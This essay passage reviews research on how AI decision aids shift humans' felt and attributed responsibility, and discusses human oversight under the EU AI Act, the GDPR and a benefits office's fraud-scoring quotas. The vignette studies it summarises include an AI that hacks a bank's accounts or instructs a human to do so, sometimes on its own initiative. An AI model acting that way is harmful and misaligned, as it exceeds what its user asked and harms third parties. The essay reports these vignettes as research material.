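Imagine a loan officer who rates her responsibility for the same bad decision at 80 out of 100 when she works alone, 41 when she works with a colleague, and 48 when she works with an AI. The 41 and 48 are rounded averages from the first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*. The 80 is invented, because nobody in the lending studies worked alone.

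AI compared with working alone: 48 − 80 = −32

AI compared with a colleague: 48 − 41 = +7

The AI lowers the loan officer's responsibility by 32 points or raises it by 7, depending on the comparison, so both views can be right about her.

Kirchkamp and Strobel ran one of the few experiments with all three groups. Their dictators felt less responsible for the outcome with a computer partner than alone, but no more responsible than with a human partner. The computer's payment went to a participant who had no say in the decision, and dictators felt 18.7 points more responsible for this person's pay than for a human partner's (interval 6.6 to 30.8). A dictator can therefore feel that a computer shares the decision and still feel more responsible for the person who receives its payment.

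The comparison also matters when a person has no control at all. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, about a car that injures a pedestrian. Participants judged the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of these people controlled the car, but participants held the two occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi, whether they imagined themselves or someone else in the car. One likely reason is that an ordinary taxi has a driver to blame. The result does not show that people would blame a passenger in a driverless taxi as much as someone who was driving.

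At the benefits office, the fraud tool's effect on caseworkers' sense of responsibility depends on what it replaces. If caseworkers used to decide alone, they will probably feel less responsible once they have a score. If the score replaces a second caseworker, they may feel about as responsible as before, or slightly more so.

### How much choice the person has

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers felt less responsible for a crash when they could select only one action, while those who could choose between two felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that the AI greyed out the actions it would not recommend, so overseers could still see them.

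Overseers who could select only one action felt much less responsible. By a rough conversion of the published statistics, the number of selectable actions accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in how responsible people felt. Overseers with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it.

It is less clear whether they shifted the responsibility to the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. The results section also reports no change for the developer, but it reports a reliable difference for the AI (p < 0.01) between the groups with one and six actions. By the same rough conversion, this difference accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation, and the written results don't specify whether the AI's rating rose or fell. Overseers who felt less responsible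 may have thought that nobody could have prevented the crash.

Nobody could have saved the drone, because every action in the last emergency led to a crash. The groups differed in how much choice they seemed to have, but not in their power to prevent the crash. An overseer with two useless buttons could feel as responsible as one with two useful ones, so the caseworker's sense of responsibility is weak evidence that she had real control. In this experiment, the AI's restrictions improved decisions only when they left a single action, and the group restricted in this way felt less responsible for its decisions.

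Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much a person actually contributes. Their measure asks how hard it is to guess someone's decisions after seeing the system's output, compared with how hard it was before:

contribution = H(decision | output) / H(decision)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a tool flags 50 of 100 claims, and a caseworker stops 45 of the flagged claims and 5 of the others. She stops half of all claims, so without the flags, her decision has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Someone who knows the flags can guess her decision correctly nine times out of ten, which reduces the entropy to about 0.47 bits. Her contribution is therefore 0.47. It would be 0 if she always followed the tool and 1 if her decisions were unrelated to it.

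In two laboratory experiments, participants sorted items into two categories with the help of systems of varying quality. Douer and Meyer's model predicted how much an ideal user would contribute, and these predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and how responsible they said they were. The main exception was participants who were bad at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than an ideal user would. People generally seem to notice when a system contributes more than they do, even if it doesn't describe itself.

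The measure captures influence rather than care. A caseworker who tossed a coin for every claim would score 1, while one who read every file and happened to agree with the tool each time would score 0, even though she would have caught any mistakes it made.

### Who chooses the harmful act

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested what happens when a human and an AI swap roles. Participants read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a powerful AI system, and the theft of millions of dollars from a bank. In some stories Brown gave an instruction and the AI hacked the accounts, and in others the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The instruction was either to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts or just to "generate money quickly". Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from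 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked the accounts | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Human | AI | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Explicit | AI | Human | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Vague | Human | AI | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Vague | AI | Human | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

With the vague instruction, whoever chose to hack the bank got most of the blame. Averaged over the two stories, the hacker got about 46 points more than whoever gave the instruction. Brown, the human, got about 22 points more blame than the AI in the same role. With the explicit instruction, role hardly mattered, but Brown still got about 35 points more than the AI.

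Carro and Lagnado explain this by perceived autonomy, as in the lending studies. A human can refuse a criminal order, so carrying it out suggests that he shares the intention. An AI that obeys may seem only to pass on the intention of the person who gave the order. However, they did not measure how autonomous participants thought the AI was. The swapped-role stories also came from a later study with different participants, who were about seven years older on average, so the 22 and 35 points are less reliable than a comparison within one experiment would be.

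Giving the AI more autonomy did not always reduce the human's blame. In another version, Brown told the AI only that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and the AI came up with both the goal and the crime. Participants still gave him 49 points of blame, about the same as when he told the AI to make money.

Meier, Wylie and Laham found less difference in how people blame humans and machines in *Who's to Blame? Blame Attribution in Autonomous Human-Machine Interactions*. Their 628 participants judged stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants gave more blame to whichever had broken a norm, and the increase was no larger for humans than for machines. This is consistent with Carro and Lagnado's conclusion that conduct matters a lot, but it doesn't support the idea that people blame a human more than a machine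 for the same conduct.

Blame also depends on who else is in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had released the AI without proper safety tests, participants blamed Brown less for his vague instruction, even though in this version he also left the AI unsupervised while he bought groceries. Participants' ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that turned the instruction into steps and a tool that carried them out. This is close to a mechanistic description because it explains the hack by how the parts worked together. Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28 with the vague instruction and did not change reliably with the explicit one, although it should have risen if such descriptions push responsibility towards the user. But the new version also gave participants two artificial systems to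 blame instead of one, and the 50 again comes from an earlier study. The result casts doubt on the simple prediction but doesn't establish the opposite one.

The caseworker resembles Brown when he acts on an AI's instruction. She is the human and the one who stops the payment, and both facts should draw blame to her. But stopping a suspicious payment is part of her job, while hacking a bank is an obvious crime, so observers should be more willing to accept that she trusted the tool.

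### What the AI advised

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real decisions and real money to test how far advice from an AI or a person excuses people. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or GPT-4 that recommended either the selfish or the generous option.

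A separate group of 633 Americans then evaluated these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a decision-maker, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker. The researchers carried out the punishments for a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators. On average, evaluators spent these amounts on punishing a selfish choice:

| Advice the decision-maker had read | From a human | From an AI |
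|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators' punishment of a selfish choice made without advice averaged 5.41 points. Selfish advice reduced this punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no reliable difference.

After each punishment, evaluators divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 percent of the responsibility to a human adviser and 35.7 percent to an AI adviser (p = 0.036). They therefore held people who followed the AI slightly more responsible, as expected from the lending studies, but did not punish them more.

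Leib and colleagues consider several reasons for this mismatch, including that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for more punishment. There may not be much to explain. With human advice, decision-makers who ignored generous advice bore about 22 points more of the responsibility than those who followed selfish advice, and their punishment was 1.86 points higher. At that rate, a difference of 2 points in responsibility would change the punishment by only

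2.05 × 1.86 / 21.85 ≈ 0.17 points

The interval around the difference between AI and human advice runs from −0.34 to 0.30, so the experiment rules out a large effect but could easily have missed one of this size.

In the experiment, evaluators who judged someone with an AI adviser read that the AI produces text "by predicting the next word in a sentence", like predictive text on a phone. Selfish advice from the AI still excused people about as much as selfish advice from a human, so AI advice can evidently work as an excuse even when observers have just read a mechanistic description of the AI. These evaluators all read the same description, so the experiment did not test whether a different one would have changed the punishment.

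Evaluators also spent slightly more punishing generous people who had ignored a human's selfish advice (2.24 points) than generous people who had received none (1.92). Mock jurors were similarly hard on doctors who overruled an AI, even when the AI had probably been wrong. The caseworker may face some disapproval for overruling a score, whatever happens to the claimant.

The decision-makers in the experiment knew that they were taking money a charity could have had, while she believed that she was stopping a fraud. Advice might excuse an honest mistake like hers more than it excuses selfishness, because it gave her a reason to think she was right.

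### Scales, stakes and points of view

The lending studies and the dictator-game experiment still have conflicting results on one comparison. People in the lending studies gave themselves more of the responsibility when their partner was an AI instead of a human, but the dictators did not. The interval around the dictators' result excludes a rise of more than about 4 points.

The scales may explain this. On the lending studies' slider, any responsibility a participant didn't assign to the AI went to the human. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked about each party separately, so their dictators could hold a computer less responsible than a human partner without rating themselves more responsible.

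The experiments also differed in what was at stake:

| Experiment | Scale | Real consequences? | Change in the person's responsibility with an AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending studies | Divided | No | +7 to +13 |
| Leib and colleagues, after selfish advice | Divided | Yes | +2 |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Separate | Yes | −2 |

Even with a divided scale, the effect was much smaller when evaluators judged real people. Perhaps people assign an imagined employee responsibility that they would not assign a real one. The difference could also arise because the AI was a teammate in the lending studies but only an adviser in the experiment by Leib and colleagues. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the lending studies with separate scales, and then with a real bonus at risk.

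Point of view seems to matter less than one might expect. In the last lending study, an AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by about the same amount whether participants imagined themselves in the job or judged Jo. The difference was 1.3 points, with a rough interval from −6 to 8.5, so the true difference could still be fairly large in either direction. Imagining yourself in a story is also a poor substitute for having hurt someone. The dictators had made a real choice before they rated their responsibility, so their ratings are better evidence about what the caseworker would feel.

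When someone has little real control, how responsible they feel may differ from how responsible others hold them. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* concerns drivers who must take over at once when the automation fails, which people find hard to do. As its full title states, people blame these drivers even for crashes "that they cannot reasonably avoid". The drone overseers, by contrast, felt less responsible when the AI left them a single action. An observer may see that someone was in charge without seeing, as she does, that she had run out of options. But the two studies used different tasks and participants, and a fair test would have a user and an observer judge the same decision.

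### An experiment to settle the question

None of these experiments varied what an AI said about itself while a user made decisions with it. An experiment that varied both this and how free the user was to disagree could test whether the words on the caseworker's screen affect how responsible she feels and how carefully she works.

Participants could review claims from real people who say they are owed a small payment for completing an online task. Some of the claims would be false. A tool would score each claim and usually be right, but participants could find its mistakes by opening the file. If a participant rejected an honest claim, the claimant would lose the money.

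Half of the participants would see "I am a statistical model. I calculate scores from patterns in past claims." The rest would see a line of similar length, such as "I have scored this claim. The score is in the box on the right." Neither version should include "the decision is yours", because that describes the user's role. The tool and its scores would be identical, so only the description could explain a difference between the groups.

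Half of each group could overrule the tool without penalty. The other half would lose part of their bonus each time they overruled it, much as the caseworker's manager marks down staff who overrule the score. Every decision would take effect, so participants could help an honest claimant, unlike the drone overseers in their last emergency. Two more groups, one working alone and one using scores from a human reviewer, would allow both comparisons that the loan officer's case requires.

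If researchers asked only people who had stopped an honest claim how responsible they felt, the description would already have affected who was in each group. For example, if the mechanistic sentence made careful people check more files, fewer of them would make mistakes, and the people left to answer would be mostly careless. Kirchkamp and Strobel avoided this problem by asking all their dictators before anyone learned the outcome. The reviewers could similarly say, after a decision but before learning the result, how responsible they would feel if it turned out to be wrong. They should rate themselves, the tool, its developer and the office on separate scales.

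Researchers would measure checking by recording whether participants opened each file, how long they read it and how many of the tool's mistakes they caught. They could use Douer and Meyer's formula to estimate how much each person contributed beyond the score. The number of mistakes caught is the more important measure, since random disagreement would also raise that estimate.

Observers would then read a record of what one reviewer did and rate how much blame she deserves. They could also pay to reduce her bonus, as the evaluators did in the experiment by Leib and colleagues. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer compared users' judgments with observers' by studying pairs in which one participant worked with an automated system. Pairing each reviewer with an observer would allow the same comparison here. Only half of the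 observers should see the tool's description of itself, because the description might change their judgment even if it had no effect on the reviewer.

To detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the rough estimate from the wording experiment on language models, each of the four main groups would need about 545 people. The same number could detect an interaction in which the description has an effect of 0.24 on people who can overrule the tool freely and none on people who pay for it:

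people per group = 31.4 / 0.24² ≈ 545

A subtler interaction would be impractical to detect. If the two effects were 0.15 and 0.09, each group would need about 8,700 people. The groups working alone or with a human reviewer could be smaller, because sharing a decision seems to have a much larger effect than wording.

The competing explanations predict different results. If perceived autonomy matters most, the mechanistic sentence should make reviewers feel more responsible and make observers blame them more, especially when overruling is free. If reviewers use the AI as an excuse and the sentence makes its score seem more objective, they should feel less responsible and open fewer files. These effects should be clearest among reviewers who lose money by overruling, since they have the most to gain from trusting the score. If the bypassing account is right, the cost of overruling should matter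 more than the sentence, because only the cost makes it harder for reviewers to act on their own judgment.

The sentence might also lead observers to blame reviewers more without making reviewers check any more files, which would not protect claimants. If the sentence had no measurable effect on felt responsibility, the interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.08, narrow enough to conclude that one session with such a sentence makes little difference. But a caseworker sees it above every file for years, so some participants should keep reviewing claims for several weeks.

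## What this means for human oversight and accountability

Benefits offices, hospitals and banks already use AI scores, and they must decide who checks them long before anyone settles how an AI should describe itself. Lawmakers' usual answer is to put a human in the loop. The experiments give some reason to doubt that this is enough. A person working with a machine may feel less responsible for the result, and observers may still blame her for a mistake, but neither reaction shows whether she could have caught it.

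### For and against a human in the loop

The main argument for a human in the loop is that someone should be answerable for the decision. A claimant can ask a caseworker why she stopped a payment, and a tribunal can question her. She may also notice things a model misses, such as that a claimant's income jumped because an employer paid three months of late wages at once. Michigan's MiDAS system operated without such a person, and most of its fraud accusations were wrong, which anyone who had opened the files might have noticed.

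In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this confidence in people is misplaced. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

His first objection is that people are bad at the job these policies give them. Police in London overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from a risk assessment tool's advice, they often do so to detain people the tool would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A judge who detains someone against a tool's advice isn't necessarily wrong, but the racial difference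 is hard to defend.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make poor systems look safe and shift the blame to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have investigated properly and did not, so they were not a pure case of a moral crumple zone, but they had not chosen to use the system.

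The evidence for the first objection is strong but not uniform. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Most of the studies he cites also predate current AI systems. And an overseer who makes slightly worse decisions on average may still be worth having if she prevents an occasional disaster. The second objection is harder to answer, because even a perfect reviewer can't make it acceptable to use a tool that nobody should have bought.

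Green wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, show evidence that their staff can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. He does not want to remove people from these decisions, and an office could meet these requirements and keep its caseworkers if it could show that they catch mistakes. The procedure would be slow, however, and nobody has shown that it prevents more harm than having a human in the loop does.

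### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop or sell them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. Overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
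- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

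None of this is binding yet. The rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. An EU benefits office that leaves its current fraud tool unchanged could therefore wait until 2030. The Act does not apply to the British Department for Work and Pensions.

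The wording of Article 14 has not changed, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest. An office that wants to prepare early has little official guidance on what "effective" oversight means.

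The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. With several exceptions, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Regulators have rejected a literal reading of the article, which would let an employer avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Green quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator's view that a decision can count as solely automated even if a human has "rubberstamped" it.

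The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sells the scores to lenders, who decide whether to lend. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, Article 22 would not cover the agency, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it did not calculate. The court closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it.

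If an outside company calculates the fraud scores and the benefits office stops nearly every payment with a high score, then by the same reasoning the score could legally count as the decision. The statement "the decision is yours" would then be wrong about both the law and the office's practice.

The ruling doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and the share of scores a caseworker follows would be a poor guide. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. But suppose she reviews 120 flagged claims and the tool is wrong about six of them. A perfect reviewer would overrule the tool six times and agree with it 95 percent of the time. Someone who overruled six claims at random would have the same record on paper, but on average would catch only

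6 × 6/120 = 0.3 mistakes

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that fills some of the gap in the law. It takes the aim of oversight to be reducing risk and identifies four things a person needs in order to do that.

**Causal power** means that a person can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the office ignores. But an unattractive option is still real. A caseworker who gets a bad mark each time she overrules the score still has the power to overrule it, even though the bad mark gives her a reason not to.

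**Epistemic access** means the person using the model knows enough about the risk and how to avert it. She needs to be able to tell when a score might be wrong, but she doesn't need to know everything about the model.

**Self-control** means that the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, she lacks self-control in this sense, however conscientious she is.

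**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions tool could have the other three and use them to mark down applicants of colour. Conflicts between two legitimate duties are probably more common. A caseworker who has to protect honest claimants and also clear a daily quota will sometimes have to neglect one of them.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If managers take away what a caseworker needs to prevent a mistake, they also remove the grounds for blaming her for it.

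The definition is a poor fit for people whose ignorance is their own fault. A caseworker who skipped her training lacks epistemic access, so by this definition she is not responsible for the mistakes that follow. Most people would blame her anyway. The best fix is probably to hold her responsible for skipping the training, which she did knowingly, and for the consequences she could have expected.

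Article 14 covers two of the four conditions, power and knowledge, fairly well but has little on intentions. It mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, although a caseworker can't judge a score without knowing whether the tool used last year's address. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, suggests that more motivating and satisfying jobs could encourage the right intentions. That is plausible, but neither paper tested whether offices that meet the conditions make fewer mistakes.

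### 480 cases in 480 minutes

Whether the caseworker meets these conditions depends largely on her workload. Suppose that a proper review of a flagged claim takes four minutes. That is enough time to open the file, compare it with the claimant's documents and decide. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she can do

480 / 4 = 120 reviews

Her office expects her to clear 480 claims, but she could review only a quarter of them even if she did nothing else. To meet the quota, she has to approve about 376 flags without reading the files. At ten seconds per click, that leaves her time to review the other 104 properly.

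If one flag in twenty is wrong, 24 of the 480 claimants flagged that day are honest. If she chooses 104 files at random, she will read about five of theirs and miss the other 19. Even if she judges every file she reads correctly, those 19 people lose their payments that day. She could instead spend one minute on every claim, which might be enough to catch glaring mistakes but not the ones that take four minutes to find. Reviewing all 480 claims properly would take four caseworkers.

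The office could make better use of her time by giving her the claims on which the tool's confidence is lowest. If 104 such claims contained 16 of the 24 mistakes, she would reach 16 honest claimants instead of five. Sterz and colleagues discuss this kind of preselection, and cite research in which a system narrowed the possible answers and a person made the final choice. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when choosing from the shorter list. But nobody would review the mistakes the tool made with high confidence, and in this example eight people would lose their payments every day as a result.

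The quota also explains how a manager could blame her unfairly without noticing. After a complaint, he looks at one file. It has an override button and the claimant's documents, and the mistake is obvious within four minutes, so he concludes that she could have caught it. She could have opened any one file, but not all of them. He set the quota, knew how long a review takes and could have hired more people or asked for fewer flags. By the conditions in Sterz and colleagues' definition, he is more responsible for the 19 missed mistakes than she is.

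The caseworker can review 104 claims a day whether or not the screen displays the words "the decision is yours". The words could improve her epistemic access if she didn't know she was allowed to overrule the score. But they can't give her more time, show her a missing bank statement or protect her from a bad mark, and they are false if the office ignores her overrides.

An AI system's mechanistic self-descriptions may affect who gets blamed for a decision, even if they don't help the employee who reviews it oversee the system. Her manager can point to them when he questions her, and the office's rules might make her formally accountable on the same basis. Similarly, if a council assigns one lifeguard to four beaches and puts up a sign with her name on it, angry parents can see whom to blame, but she is no more able to save everyone.

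In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings worries that interfaces can weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. A disclaimer could instead make users feel responsible for things they cannot control. The drone experiment gives some reason for concern, since people with two useless options felt about as responsible for the crash as people with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices.

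### Does accountability make people check?

Suppose the office cuts the quota to 120 so that the caseworker has time to read every file. Telling her she will have to answer for her decisions might make her use that time well, or might only make her nervous.

Researchers first studied this question in aviation. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Paying a fraudster the tool did not flag is an omission error, and stopping an honest claimant's payment because of a high score is a commission error.

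In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students showed less automation bias if the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins later cited the experiment in a thesis as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

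Professionals did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked trained pilots to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can't add much. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, since careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

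These studies are decades old, and decisions in a cockpit differ from those in a benefits office. Recent work does not settle whether the same holds for AI tools. The 2026 drone experiment did not vary whether people had to answer for their choices, but it did find that the overseers who felt least responsible made the best decisions. Feeling responsible is therefore not a reliable sign of good decisions, at least when the AI is right.

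What people are accountable for probably matters as much as whether they are accountable. The office can judge the caseworker by whether her decisions turned out to be right (outcome accountability) or by how she reached them, such as which documents she read and why she trusted them (process accountability).

Outcome accountability seems fairer to claimants, but it can push her towards the score if some mistakes are easier to discover than others. Suppose the office eventually discovers every payment to a fraudster but learns of a wrongly stopped payment only if the claimant appeals, which one in five do. It punishes both mistakes equally when it finds them. If she thinks a claimant is honest with probability p, her risk of punishment is p/5 if she stops the payment and 1 − p if she lets it through. Stopping it is safer for her whenever

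p/5 < 1 − p, which means p < 5/6

She would protect herself by stopping payments to people she thinks are 80 percent likely to be honest. The score makes this easier, because observers tend to be lenient towards people who followed advice.

Process accountability avoids this problem, since a careful review is a good defence however the case turns out. But Sterz and colleagues point out that it can backfire if overseers have to file a report only when they override the system. Someone who suspects a mistake but can't easily explain why may let the output stand. Some agencies already require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. Asking overseers for a short explanation whether they follow the system or override it would remove the extra burden on disagreement. They could still paste the same sentence into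 every file, so someone would have to read a sample of the explanations.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to find out whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they catch errors and override the right outputs.

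The office with the quota of 480 could pass a simple checklist, because its caseworker has taken the course, knows about automation bias and has a working override button. A better checklist would cover workload, but Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding items indefinitely. They also worry that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

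An empirical test would expose the problem. The office might assemble 1,000 flagged claims that investigators have already resolved, including 50 wrong flags. If a caseworker catches 40 of the 50, her detection rate is 80 percent, with a rough interval of 67 to 89 percent. The office would also need to count how many correct flags she overrules, because someone who overruled every flag would catch all 50 mistakes. At 120 reviews a day, the test would take one person more than eight working days.

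A test with only 100 claims and half the flags wrong would be quicker, but it would make the office look better than it is. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. A caseworker who finds a mistake in every second file will stay more alert than she would in her normal job. The testers should keep her usual quota for the same reason.

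Some requirements are difficult to test, however long the test runs. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, whereas investigators can usually establish whether a claim was fraudulent. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after software updates or staff changes, and that small businesses may not be able to afford one. They suggest combining the methods and running an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist would be enough to show that oversight is nominal in an office where the quota allows one minute for a review that takes four.

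### Design choices and what they cost

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats users, technical design and organisations as separate influences on automation bias. An organisation can therefore change more than the wording users see. The table lists some of the options and the kind of support each one has.

| Choice | Main support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the AI describes itself | Experiments, mostly with no average effect on responsibility | Cheap, but may distract from better measures |
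| Offer real alternatives | One experiment on felt responsibility, and argument | Some fraudulent payments continue for longer |
| Have users form a view before seeing the score | Experiments on decisions | Slower work, and users like the system less |
| Give users time and authority to refuse | Argument and arithmetic | More staff, or fewer flags |
| Record reasons for every decision | Argument | About a minute per claim |
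| Name the duties of developer, deployer and user | Law and argument | Paperwork, and a risk of new scapegoats |

The wording experiments give little reason to think that "I am only a statistical model" would help the caseworker much. A more useful mechanistic self-description would help her decide what to check, for example "About one in twenty of my flags is wrong, and I have not seen the claimant's bank statements." The AI Act will require providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions they give to deployers, but it will not require them to show it on the caseworker's screen. Longer explanations can do harm. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and one in which making a model transparent left people less able to detect its errors.

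The caseworker should have a real option between stopping a payment and ignoring the flag. For instance, she could ask the claimant for one document and keep paying in the meantime. The argument for this is that it would prevent harm to honest claimants while the caseworker finds out more.

Better evidence supports having people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Green and Sterz et al. both cite experiments in which this reduced people's dependence on the system or improved their decisions, although people were less willing to accept such systems. This approach would be awkward in the benefits office, where a claim enters the caseworker's queue only if the tool flags it. To hide the score from her, the office would have to mix in unflagged claims, and adding one for every flagged claim would double her work.

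Giving caseworkers enough time would cost the most. The office could hire three more caseworkers, or raise the threshold until the tool flags only 120 claims a day and accept that it will miss some fraud. Giving caseworkers authority would cost less, since the manager only has to stop marking down staff who overrule the score. No experiment has compared these quotas, but none is needed to show that caseworkers can't review a file without enough time to read it.

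Records would help both the claimants and the caseworker. Deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but the logs don't have to show why the caseworker agreed with a score. If writing down a reason takes a minute, each claim takes five minutes instead of four, and she can review only 96 a day. The office could limit the extra time by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, chosen after she has decided them. Recording how long each file was open would also protect her by showing anyone investigating a mistake how little time she had.

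The AI Act already divides many of the duties. Providers must build in means of oversight and set out which of their managers and staff are responsible for what. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including how human oversight will work and how people can complain. An office that puts its own name on a tool it bought, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties as well.

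It is fair to give people duties only if they have the power to carry them out. The developer can measure the error rate, the manager can set the quota, and the caseworker can read the files she has time for and report that there are too many. If an honest claimant's file was one of the 376 she had to click through, the manager should be the one to explain why nobody read it.
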